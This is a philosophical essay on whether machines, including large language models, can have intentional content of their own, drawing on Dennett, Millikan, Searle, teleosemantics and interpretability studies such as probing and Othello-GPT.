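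To avoid the inner observer of the interpreter regress, he says that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment directly into discrete states without anyone choosing how. But if a physical process can do this in an organism, dividing up physical states doesn't in general require a prior mapmaker. He could say that the organism's way of doing it is special because experience comes with it, but this assumes the connection between grouping and experience that his argument was supposed to establish.

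Lerchner's conclusion also concerns consciousness more than aboutness. He agrees that sensors and limbs would solve "the referential aspect" of the symbol grounding problem by connecting a robot's symbols with the physical world, but denies that they would give the robot any experience of meaning. On his account, a robot's symbols could therefore refer to things around it even if the robot felt nothing.

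## Whether a machine's content can be its own

Fodor and Searle disagreed about whether thinking is computation over symbols, but they agreed about the intentionality of artefacts. When Dennett proposed a vending machine as a simple case of misrepresentation, Fodor answered that it was irrelevant because Searle was right that such things have "only derived intentionality". *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) reports this exchange and argues against both Fodor and Searle.

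A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for other people to read. If an engineer puts the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think he is talking to someone, but the computer is still a tool, and its only goal is one that people gave it. A chess program has the goal of winning and states that are about positions on the board, but people gave it that goal too. Many philosophers conclude that no machine, however sophisticated, could have more than derived intentionality. Dennett is right to call this a persuasive theme rather than an argument, because a few examples don't show what every machine must be like.

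The word "derived" is also ambiguous. Horst's *Symbols, Computation* (2012) distinguishes a causal sense from a conceptual one. In the causal sense, a thing X has a meaning derivatively if:

1. X has that meaning.
2. Something else, Y, has the same meaning.
3. Y's having it is at least part of the cause of X's having it.

In the conceptual sense, "means" stands for one property when we apply it to thoughts and another when we apply it to symbols, and the second property depends on the first. "Healthy" works like this, since a healthy diet is one that makes people healthy.

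As Horst points out, Searle's examples show at most that familiar symbols, such as sentences, get their meanings causally from thoughts. Fodor can agree and still hold that symbols in the brain get theirs in another way. One person's thoughts can also help to cause another person's beliefs. If a woman tells her neighbour that the baker's is shut, her belief helps to cause him to believe the same thing, but his belief is still his own. Searle could reply that she caused him to form the belief without giving it its meaning. But then a machine's content is borrowed only if it depends on someone's thoughts in some way beyond being partly caused by them.

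### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett describes a soft-drink machine in the United States that contains a device for testing coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q "means", in his scare quotes, that there is a US quarter here now. The device sometimes rejects good quarters, and metal discs of a certain kind, K, reliably put it into Q. Physics explains the device's responses to both discs and quarters. Accepting a disc is a mistake only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

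Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. The machine works exactly as before, but different acceptances now count as mistakes.

| What someone inserts | Does the device go into Q? | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
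| US quarter | Yes | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Yes | Mistake | Correct |
| Disc of kind K | Yes | Mistake | Mistake |

According to Dennett, the state's content changes when someone selects the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for this, the first quarter-balboa it accepts is already a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean *quarter-balboa* once someone sees that the machine is useful and puts it to work. (A stricter historical theory would say that the stray machine still has its old function, so its first acceptance is a mistake.)

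Fodor and Searle could accept most of this, because they regard talk of a vending machine's mistakes as metaphor. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose a man called Jones has seen horses all his life, and someone takes him to a planet that has "schmorses", animals of another kind that look just like horses. He sees one. Fodor and Searle hold that there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett holds that people are like the vending machine in this respect. What Jones's state is about depends on what it is for, and if that doesn't settle which belief he has, there is no fact about which he has.

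### The robot and its sleeper

In Dennett's second case, a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. Her descendants may not look after the capsule, so she has to design something that will. She could build a fixed installation in a good spot, but it couldn't move if someone wanted to build a motorway there. Instead, she builds a giant robot, puts the capsule inside, and goes to sleep.

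The sleeper can't guide her robot, so it has to find energy, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and hers must work out when to compete or cooperate with them. It will need to monitor its own states and will be able to report on them. It may pursue projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. On the view that Fodor and Searle share, it still only *seems* to plan and decide, because its intentionality derives from its role as her protector.

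Dennett replies that the same reasoning applies to people. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. People can ignore this purpose and pursue others, as the robot can, but they would not exist without it. If the robot's intentionality derives from its builder, ours derives from our genes, and the genes are the "Unmeant Meaners". Dennett admits this is awkward because genes can't represent anything, so he traces our intentionality to natural selection, which has no foresight but can still favour a trait for one of its effects rather than another.

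In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett says he was surprised that philosophers dismissed this argument as too radical, since its biology is uncontroversial. But the biology doesn't settle the philosophical question. Anyone who denies that the robot has content of its own because something else made it for a purpose must say the same about people. One could instead start from the fact that people have thoughts of their own, and conclude that being made for a purpose doesn't prevent this. Dennett's comparison refutes the claim that being an artefact is enough to prevent something from having content of its own, but it doesn't show that human thoughts have only borrowed content.

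### Whether selection designs as a programmer does

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that natural selection doesn't explain our intentionality the way a programmer explains a computer's. His first objection comes from Elliott Sober. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. That one passes the trait on to a daughter, while the other dies young. The daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Selection seems only to eliminate animals, not to give the survivors their traits. Neander replies that selection over many generations does help explain traits, and Nanay regards the issue as unsettled.

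His second objection concerns types. A programmer's plan covers every machine built to it, but selection acted on hearts that stopped beating long ago. It can give a man's heart a function only if his heart is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to define the type:

- Defining it by function would be circular, since function is what we are trying to explain.
- Defining it by shape fails because a fish's heart differs greatly from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
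- Defining it by descent fails because an eagle's wing descends from an ancient amphibian's foreleg but isn't a foreleg.

Nanay concludes that counting only recent ancestors brings function back into the definition, because how far back "recent" goes depends on what selection favoured each part for. Eyes, unlike forelimbs, have had the same job since the ancient amphibian.

A defender of etiological functions can avoid the circle by saying that a part has the function of doing F if it descends from parts that selection favoured for doing F and selection hasn't since favoured their descendants for something else. This defines function by the history of selection, without first sorting parts into hearts and other things. Nanay's argument also does little to support Searle, since Nanay says it doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

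### Where purpose starts

Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a longer chain of purposes. A training procedure called gradient descent optimised a language model, people optimised the procedure, and evolution optimised people. If every purpose has to come from an earlier one, it is hard to see how the chain could begin. The following three claims can't all be true:

1. Some things have purposes.
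2. Anything with a purpose got it from something that already had one.
3. No chain of borrowed purposes goes back for ever or runs in a circle.

Unlike the interpreter regress, this one goes back in time, and it threatens any theory on which content depends on purpose.

Dennett and Millikan reject the second claim. For Dennett, the chain ends in natural selection, "a blind and unrepresenting source" of our ability to represent. But he also says natural selection has intentionality "just as real" as ours. If he means this literally, we can ask where natural selection got it. The answer works better if natural selection has no purposes at all, and the etiological account of function doesn't require it to have any.

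Dretske told Dennett that people could build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality through learning, but not one that had it when it was created. The functions that a robot's engineers planned are theirs, but its states can gain others as it learns from what happens to it. Dennett objects that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give functions to acquired states, selection can give them to inborn ones. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo has learned nothing yet, but it looks for other eggs in the nest and rolls them over the edge, and the purpose of this behaviour is to get rid of its rivals.

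This is a good reply to Dretske's claim that there are no innate concepts or beliefs, but it leaves open whether learning can give a machine content of its own. Suppose that in its second century the robot learns that a certain tremor comes before a landslide, and starts to move away whenever it detects that tremor. Its engineers gave it the goal of keeping the capsule safe, but they hadn't thought of this, so the content *landslide coming* didn't come from them. A machine can therefore get its goals from its engineers and still acquire contents that nobody gave it.

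A third answer is that purpose had no sharp beginning. Similarly, every mammal had a mammal for a mother, yet mammals haven't always existed, because some of their ancestors were neither clearly mammals nor clearly something else. Demski suggests that processes a little like optimisation can arise by chance and select for processes that resemble it more, so purpose can "arise by increments". On this view, the second claim holds for clear cases of purpose but not for the earliest ones. This fits the appeal to natural selection and explains why nobody could date the first purpose. But it leaves open what increased at each step, so it also needs a theory of function.

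### Original and intrinsic

A reader of Demski's essay notes that philosophers have often confused original content with *intrinsic* content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Content can have one of these properties without the other, because being original depends on where the content came from and being intrinsic depends on what maintains it.

| | From no other mind | From another mind |
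|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on interpretation | The frog's state *R*, on Millikan's theory | The robot's built-in danger signal, on a historical theory |
| Depends on interpretation | Human beliefs, on Dennett's theory, where rival interpretations are equally good | Printed words |

Fodor's remark about vending machines treats "intrinsic" and "original" as the same thing. So does the argument that, because programmers gave a computer's states their meaning, the meaning exists only in the minds of programmers and users. A loaf is still a loaf after its baker dies, and the robot's danger signal might likewise still be about danger after everyone has forgotten who built the robot. The vending machine is different, because its owner can change what Q is about by giving the machine another job.

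Dennett makes a related mistake in the other direction when he says that our meaning is "just as derived, and hence just as subject to indeterminacy" as the vending machine's. Being derived doesn't make a thing indeterminate, since the date on a coin comes from the mint and is still definite.

Dennett's better argument is that natural selection left no record of what a signal in the brain was supposed to mean. Many animals, from fish to people, have brain mechanisms that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing you. The signal might mean *vertical symmetry*, *someone is looking at you* or *predator, rival or mate*. Dennett thinks the only basis for choosing between such readings is the functions we can make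 sense of.

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that poor evidence about a history doesn't make the history itself indeterminate. She accepts that it is sometimes vague what selection favoured a trait for, but holds that this vagueness is local. On her view, the fish's signal may be vague between a few closely related contents, but it can't be reinterpreted to mean something entirely different.

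Millikan also argues that facts about design are more basic than the intentional stance. Suppose you saw one corner of a sheet of paper, with marks that matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought someone had made it as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are a reason to expect more only if selection or a designer made the agent to act sensibly. Dennett could accept this as a point about evidence and still hold that having beliefs consists in showing the right pattern of behaviour. But if Millikan is right, he can't argue from our freedom in interpreting behaviour that nature's purposes are equally open to interpretation.

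If content can be intrinsic without being original, it is unclear why its origin should matter. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, argues that if derived and underived representations differ only in how they got their content, the difference isn't important for cognition. This seems right about what a state does now, since two robots with the same danger signal would flee in the same way even if engineers had designed the signal in one and the other had learned it. Origin still matters for explaining how there came to be content at all, as the regress of purposes showed.

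### Content from consciousness

Other philosophers think that neither history nor use could give a state content of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the theory that all actual intentional states either consist in conscious experience or get their content at least partly from states that do. A conscious experience is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing red or feeling pain.

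Horgan and Tienson (2002) give the best-known argument for a close link between experience and content. When someone sees a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of an object at a certain place, so the experience already seems to be about something. They hold that there is also something it feels like to think a thought. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about paying visits or about relatives who visit, and they say that thinking one feels different from thinking the other. They conclude that two creatures with the same experiences throughout their lives would share many perceptual contents, and therefore the beliefs based on them and many further beliefs.

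Supporters of the view that content comes from experience also cite a brain in a vat, which a computer stimulates exactly as the world stimulates a normally embodied twin. When the twin believes she is sipping a drink on a beach, the brain seems to believe the same. This is difficult for causal theories, because the computer causes the brain's states. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Horgan and Tienson's argument supports only the claim that *some* content comes from experience.

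A more ambitious argument starts from determinacy. No physical fact seems to settle whether a woman means *plus* or *quus*, or whether she is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. Yet people do mean one thing and not the other, so supporters conclude that experience must make the difference. Kripke had already objected that even if she had a special kind of headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, it wouldn't help her work out whether to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Supporters can reply that the experience of meaning *plus*, unlike a headache, includes its content. That avoids Kripke's objection but assumes the content the theory was supposed to explain. Adam Pautz, who favours a form of the theory, points out another drawback. If physical facts don't fix content but experience does, physical facts don't fix experience either, and physicalism about the mind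 is false.

Robert Wilson doubts that thoughts have a distinctive feel. When he thought that George Bush was president, he noticed sounds and images from a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought and noticed no such sounds or images.

The theory also has to deal with unconscious states. Most people believe that grass is green even when they are thinking about something else, and psychologists attribute content to early stages of vision that nobody experiences. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* calls the theory a "nonstarter" for this reason. That is too quick, because its supporters have several replies:

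- Some deny that such states really have content. Galen Strawson says that to have a belief is only to be disposed to have certain conscious states.
- Some suggest that certain unconscious states are experiences we don't notice.
- Others say that these states borrow their content from conscious ones. On Uriah Kriegel's version, an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it.

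Each of these replies has difficulties. A man may sincerely think that women are as capable as men and yet regularly treat them as if they weren't. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, even though he isn't disposed to think it consciously. Kriegel's version can allow for this belief only by making its content depend on an interpreter.

### Searle's connection principle

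Searle's own version concerns how thoughts present their objects. Someone can think of Venus as Hesperus without thinking of it as Phosphorus, and Searle calls this difference one of *aspectual shape*. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, his argument runs:

1. All intentional states have an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have them, have an aspectual shape.
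3. So all intentional states are either conscious or dispositions to have conscious states.

Searle calls this conclusion the *connection principle*. It allows that a sleeping person can believe that grass is green, but it implies that most of the unconscious states cognitive scientists study aren't about anything.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is doubtful. A star-tracking program might keep one record for a bright object in the evening and another for a bright object in the morning. It updates them separately, and a command that mentions one has no effect on the other until an astronomer merges them. If the records are about anything, they are about Venus in two different ways, and this difference affects what the program does. Searle would reply that the program has no point of view, so the records present Venus to nobody. But if presenting something in a certain way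 requires a conscious point of view by definition, the second premise is true only because of how he defines "aspectual shape". Robert Van Gulick makes this criticism. Fodor and Ernest Lepore add that no account of "potentially conscious" makes the principle both plausible and a threat to cognitive science.

If content comes from consciousness, a machine without experiences has no content of its own, whatever its history and however well it behaves. Lerchner's argument about the mapmaker assumes roughly the same thing. But the theory doesn't rule out original content in artefacts. If the survival robot were conscious, it could have original content even though someone built it for a purpose. Without consciousness, it would have none, even if it made plans and reported on its own states, and the same would be true of a frog without experiences.

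### Content and answerability

John Haugeland and Robert Brandom base original intentionality on responsibility rather than experience. Brandom compares a person who says "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sounds in front of red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person has committed herself to the thing's being coloured, has given up the right to call it green, and may owe a reason if someone challenges her. For Brandom, a claim's content depends on what it commits a speaker to and what entitles her to make it, and speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements.

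Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, put more weight on the individual's commitment to getting things right. A chess player who seems to see a rook move diagonally looks again or suspects a trick. If illegal moves kept appearing, she would have to give up the idea that she was watching chess. A system that accepted any result would have no stake in whether it was right.

*Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* (Tortoreto 2026) applies a view of this kind to language models. Words on a page have fixed meanings that readers give them, whereas a language model produces new sentences that suit their context. Tortoreto calls the model's intentionality *dynamic derived intentionality*. It goes beyond the derived intentionality of a page or a map, but falls short of original intentionality because the model isn't a subject who can answer for its commitments.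 The proposal doesn't rest on consciousness or biology.

Tortoreto compares language models with people's implicit beliefs, such as assumptions they act on without stating. In both cases, the vehicles are opaque, distributed states that the system acquired from statistical patterns. Tortoreto holds this similarity fixed to highlight one difference, the *answerability gap*. The model operates through meanings it doesn't own ("semantic parasitism"). When developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, they adjust it to norms that belong to the raters.

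One objection to all views of this kind is that they exclude too much. Nobody can hold a frog or a baby answerable for a commitment, but both seem to see things and sometimes get them wrong. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* reports that Carl Sachs therefore recognises two kinds of original intentionality, one that involves reasons and language and one that doesn't. This division seems sensible. Being able to give reasons helps explain how someone can be responsible for a claim, but a state can have a correctness condition without anyone being responsible for it.

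The social version also has to explain how speakers keep track of one another's commitments. If keeping track means representing what others have said, each speaker already has states with content, and the account is circular. Brandom answers that people can treat a move as correct or incorrect in practice, by rewarding or punishing it, before anyone can describe the rule. This may avoid the circularity, but a pack of dogs can punish a member too, so he has to say which practices of punishment create content.

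Tortoreto's point about training has a similar difficulty. Children also learn norms that first belonged to other people, and parents correct their sentences for years. A defender can say that children eventually take over the norms, and can then challenge a correction or apologise for a false statement. But ownership then depends on what a speaker can now do with a norm, not on where it came from, so the human origin of a machine's norms can't count against it. This reply also raises the question of how much a machine would have to do. The survival robot makes agreements with other robots, which could refuse to deal with it again if it broke one. It is unclear on the normative view as it stands whether this makes the robot answerable or only makes it behave as if it were. Tortoreto calls the gap "architectural, not metaphysical", and allows that a system built very differently from today's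 language models could in principle close it.

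## What the internal states of language models represent

When someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Poland, the program computes long lists of numbers before it prints "Warsaw". Those numbers might represent a city in Poland, how often the word "Warsaw" follows certain other words, or nothing.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a *vector* for each one, often a list of thousands of numbers. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, traces this method to a proposal by linguists in the 1950s that a word's meaning can be represented by where it occurs in texts. Early systems counted which words appeared near each other, so one number in the vector for "dog" might record how often "dog" appeared near "bark". In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues instead trained a small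 neural network to predict missing words and took the vectors from its weights. These vectors worked better and needed fewer numbers.

Those vectors stayed the same in every sentence, so "bank" had a single vector for riverbanks and lenders. The *transformer*, the design behind current models, changes each token's vector to suit the surrounding text. To update the vector *xᵢ* of one token, it scores every token *j* that it can draw on:

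score(*i*, *j*) = (*Q* *xᵢ*) · (*K* *xⱼ*)

Here *Q* and *K* are matrices that the network learns, and the dot product is large when the two resulting vectors are long and point the same way. The network turns the scores into positive weights *aᵢⱼ* that add up to 1, and adds to *xᵢ* the sum

Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* *V* *xⱼ*,

where *V* is a third learned matrix. In "the river burst its bank", the token "bank" might give most weight to "river", so its new vector will differ from the one it gets in a sentence about loans. The network repeats this with different matrices through many layers, with other calculations in between. The vectors it produces along the way are its *activations*, and these are the vehicles whose content is in dispute.

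The final vector determines a probability for every possible next token. In *pre-training*, a program runs the network on huge amounts of text and adjusts its weights to reduce

−log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "Warsaw" and *p* was ¼, the loss is 2 bits. If *p* was ½, it is 1 bit. The loss is the same whether the sentence is true or false.

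Chatbot developers then *fine-tune* the network. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they find more helpful, honest or harmless. A second network learns to predict their ratings, and the training program adjusts the first network so that its answers score higher.

### The case for reference to the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn what words refer to. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their story of two English speakers on separate desert islands who talk over a telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies look sensible,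 but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word "coconut" with one.

The *vector grounding problem* is Harnad's problem about symbols applied to vectors. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named it, and their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version 2026) argues that language models can solve it. They don't claim that a model whose states have content must be conscious or understand language.

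They also set aside several other things that people call grounding. One can link a word to an image, to other words or to an entry in a database, but each of these links connects one representation with another. What matters is *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. On their account, a state has it if:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through some causal connection.
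2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models can meet the first condition because they are trained on text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they have seen and done. This connection to the world is indirect, but people have many indirect connections too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, and can think about it because others have told them about it. Unlike text-only models, people also have some direct connections to the world.

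Williams points out that the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there are coconuts nearby, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional. This is less of a problem for general facts. If Poland's capital had always been Kraków, many sentences in the training text would have been different, and so would the model's activations. But the text also carries information about what its writers believed, so what the activations represent depends mostly on the second condition.

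Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument for that condition on fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Training then strengthens whatever internal states lead to accurate answers. If one of these states helps because it carries information about which city is Poland's capital, it persists for that reason and acquires the function of carrying that information. It can then fail to perform that function, so a model that sometimes invents facts may still have states about the world.

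Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content, since models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance is separate from content, and that many simple organisms have states with content. Their reply is good, and Shea's example supports it. The volunteer who learned to press a key for points acquired a new function within minutes, but we wouldn't expect her overall abilities to have improved much.

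It does commit them to a verdict like the one on Swampman. They imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one. The two would give the same answers to every question, but on their account the model that was only pre-trained lacks whatever contents the other gained from fine-tuning.

They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. People can express one fact in a vast number of sentences. A network with limited capacity will predict more of them if it stores the fact once than if it memorises each sentence, so training to predict text may favour states that track the facts that the text expresses. Grindrod answers that a model could learn to predict text in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing. This shows that good prediction doesn't require a connection with the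 world, but a model may still have one if the world helped to shape the text it was trained on.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can itself set a task. If a prompt lists a few colour words with their coordinates on a colour chart and ends with "cyan", the right continuation depends on what cyan looks like. But the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is less clear that anything has undergone selection. A short list of examples also fits more than one rule, as Kripke's sceptic would point out. "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo" fits both *name the capital* and *name the city that most people think is the capital*.

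### Whose approval training tracks

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the activations of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

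A language model trained on human ratings might come to represent what raters believe rather than what is true. Suppose raters are right about 95 questions out of 100. A state that tracks the truth will lead to the answer they prefer 95 times, and one that tracks the raters' beliefs will do so all 100 times. Training therefore favors the second state on the five questions that raters get wrong.

A better correlation does not by itself settle what a state represents. The content of the frog's state *R* depended on the fact that flies fed the frog. For a model that learns from ratings, the only counterpart to being fed is approval, and the fact that Warsaw is the capital contributes to approval only through the raters' belief that it is. The challenge is therefore serious for any state that exists only because of ratings.

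Cojocariu (2026) raises a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that natural selection favoured for feeding and fleeing, but developers select language models for producing suitable language. Cojocariu concludes that a model's selection history is connected with the world through the people who rate its answers.

Both arguments may prove too much. A schoolteacher marks answers by what she believes, so by the same reasoning a pupil who learns from her marks that Warsaw is Poland's capital would have a belief about her opinions. Presumably he doesn't, and one reason is that he also gets feedback that doesn't depend on her opinions. For example, if he goes to Kraków to visit the Polish parliament, he won't find it there.

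Some AI systems also get feedback that doesn't depend on human judgment. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the positions of a robot's limbs and records of its movements. They argue that training preserves some of these models' states because they help the robot act successfully. A robot that misjudges where a cup is will knock it over even if everyone watching makes the same mistake. Developers also train models on programming tasks that reward code for passing a test. So the argument from ratings applies only to some states of some models, and the answer may differ between a model's states about Polish cities and its states about code.

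The conference paper adds that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, we can't determine from a chatbot's good answers which side is right. On questions about capitals, a state about what people believe would produce almost the same answers as a state about the facts, because people's beliefs about capitals are mostly true.

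### Functions from deployment

Everyone in this dispute looks for a state's function in its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to look at what people use the system for. ("Metasemantics" is the study of what gives words or states their meanings.) It defines *deployment functions* at two levels:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
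2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

One objection is that engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can't intend the parts to do it. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but the paper argues that the minerals still had the function of forming plates, because that is how they served the Romans' purpose for the concrete.

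Suppose a publisher takes a model that has only been pre-trained and sells it as a chatbot that answers geography questions. When a user asks for Poland's capital, the model enters a state, W, that leads it to print "Warsaw". In a case Williams invents, Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but for a short while the news hardly spreads and people go on writing "Warsaw". If W got its function from being trained to predict text, and this training gave it no function of tracking the facts, W is still correct. If W got its function from the publisher's use of the model, it is now false.

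The table adds a second version of the chatbot, which the publisher has fine-tuned for accuracy.

| Source of W's function | What W is about | Is W false after the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, as a predictor of text | Which word usually comes next | No |
| Fine-tuning, according to the conference paper | What people believe the capital is | No |
| Fine-tuning, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière | Which city is the capital | Yes |
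| Deployment to answer geography questions | Which city is the capital | Yes |

Suppose a linguist uses the first version, with the same weights, to study how people finish sentences. On the deployment view, W is then about usage and is correct. If the linguist and the publisher's customers use the model on the same afternoon, W's content changes from one query to the next, much as the content of the internal state of Dennett's vending machine changed when the machine was moved to Panama.

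The main argument for the proposal is that it suits the aims of researchers who study representations in models. They mostly want to predict and repair failures in the models' current tasks, and an old training objective may have little to do with those tasks. That is a good reason for an engineer to call W false. But the resulting content comes from people's purposes, so it is derived, and the proposal doesn't answer Harnad's question about meaning that belongs to the system itself.

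The definition also has trouble with broken components. According to the paper, a component that fails to carry its information is malfunctioning. But as worded, the definition gives a component a function only if it contributes to the system's purpose. A component that always fails contributes nothing, so it has no function and cannot malfunction. The definition probably needs to refer to what components of that kind *usually* contribute, which brings back the problem of the baby whose heart was too deformed to pump.

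Many newer systems combine one or more language models with a memory, a search engine and the ability to run programs, which raises a further difficulty for every row of the table. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the original model, to a planning module or to the whole system as it works through a task. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

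### What probes can find

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), argue that a model's activations refer to objects and have truth conditions, regardless of whether its output text does. They test this claim against leading theories of representation, including those that require a state to carry information about the world and those that require it to share the world's structure. They use *probing* to argue that activations carry information about the world.

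A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to decode the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia. Dates lay along particular directions, so an event's activation fell between those of earlier and later events. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models colour words and measured how similar the resulting activations were. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match with a standard map of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant.

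Such results show that the information is there, but they are surprisingly easy to get. If each activation contains 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit 100 cities to any latitudes, even random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on cities they left out of training.

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which large models come to organise their inputs in the same way because they all approximate a single reality. The evidence is that, as models improve, inputs with similar representations in one model increasingly have similar representations in another. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) replied by proving that larger models have more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more local similarities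 remained.

Even if a language model's internal states really match some pattern in the world, the match might have no effect on what the model does. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror some pattern in her surroundings. Nothing in her brain responds to the shades, so they don't represent the pattern. Similarly, a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use.

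### What changing a state adds

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers change the state and see what happens. The best-known early example uses the board game Othello. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns the discs already on the board, but a game transcript lists only the moves.

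In 2023 Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. It received no rules and no picture of the board, yet its activations encoded the position. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations that corresponded to whether a square was *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, from the point of view of the player about to move. When they altered the activations to change a disc's owner, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If an experimenter changes the white disc to black in the activations, there is nothing left to trap, and the model should stop predicting that move unless another line of discs makes it legal.

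This is much better evidence of representation than a probe alone provides. Unlike a probe, it shows that later parts of the network rely on the state, and do so in the way one would expect if it stood for the owner of that square.

The Othello result is weaker evidence that models represent anything beyond text. In Othello, the sequence of moves completely determines the position, so the state of the board is also a fact about the transcript. By contrast, no amount of text makes Warsaw the capital of Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case because they have fixed rules and a fixed set of pieces.

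Williams describes two experiments on ordinary language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave a model the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a vector to its activations, which changed its leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other prompts. The model then tended to print "Beijing" where it would have printed "China", and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia". Often the answer didn't change, but the right city rose in the model's ranking of possible answers. In 37% of cases the intervention had no effect. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

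Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the values the probe associated with its true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at completing sentences like "Tokyo is located in the country of". Pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

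### Whether shared structure is enough

The activations in these experiments seem to share a structure with the world. Cities whose vectors lie in a certain direction from one another lie in a corresponding direction on the globe, and a single step leads from each country to its capital. Newman's objection showed that shared structure is too common to determine content. Williams accepts this and adds two requirements:

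1. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the structure.
2. The system's success must depend on how closely the structure matches the thing it represents.

Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence that the first requirement is met, because the step from country to capital affects the model's output. The second requirement is needed because a structure that a system uses will also match many irrelevant things. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches anything.

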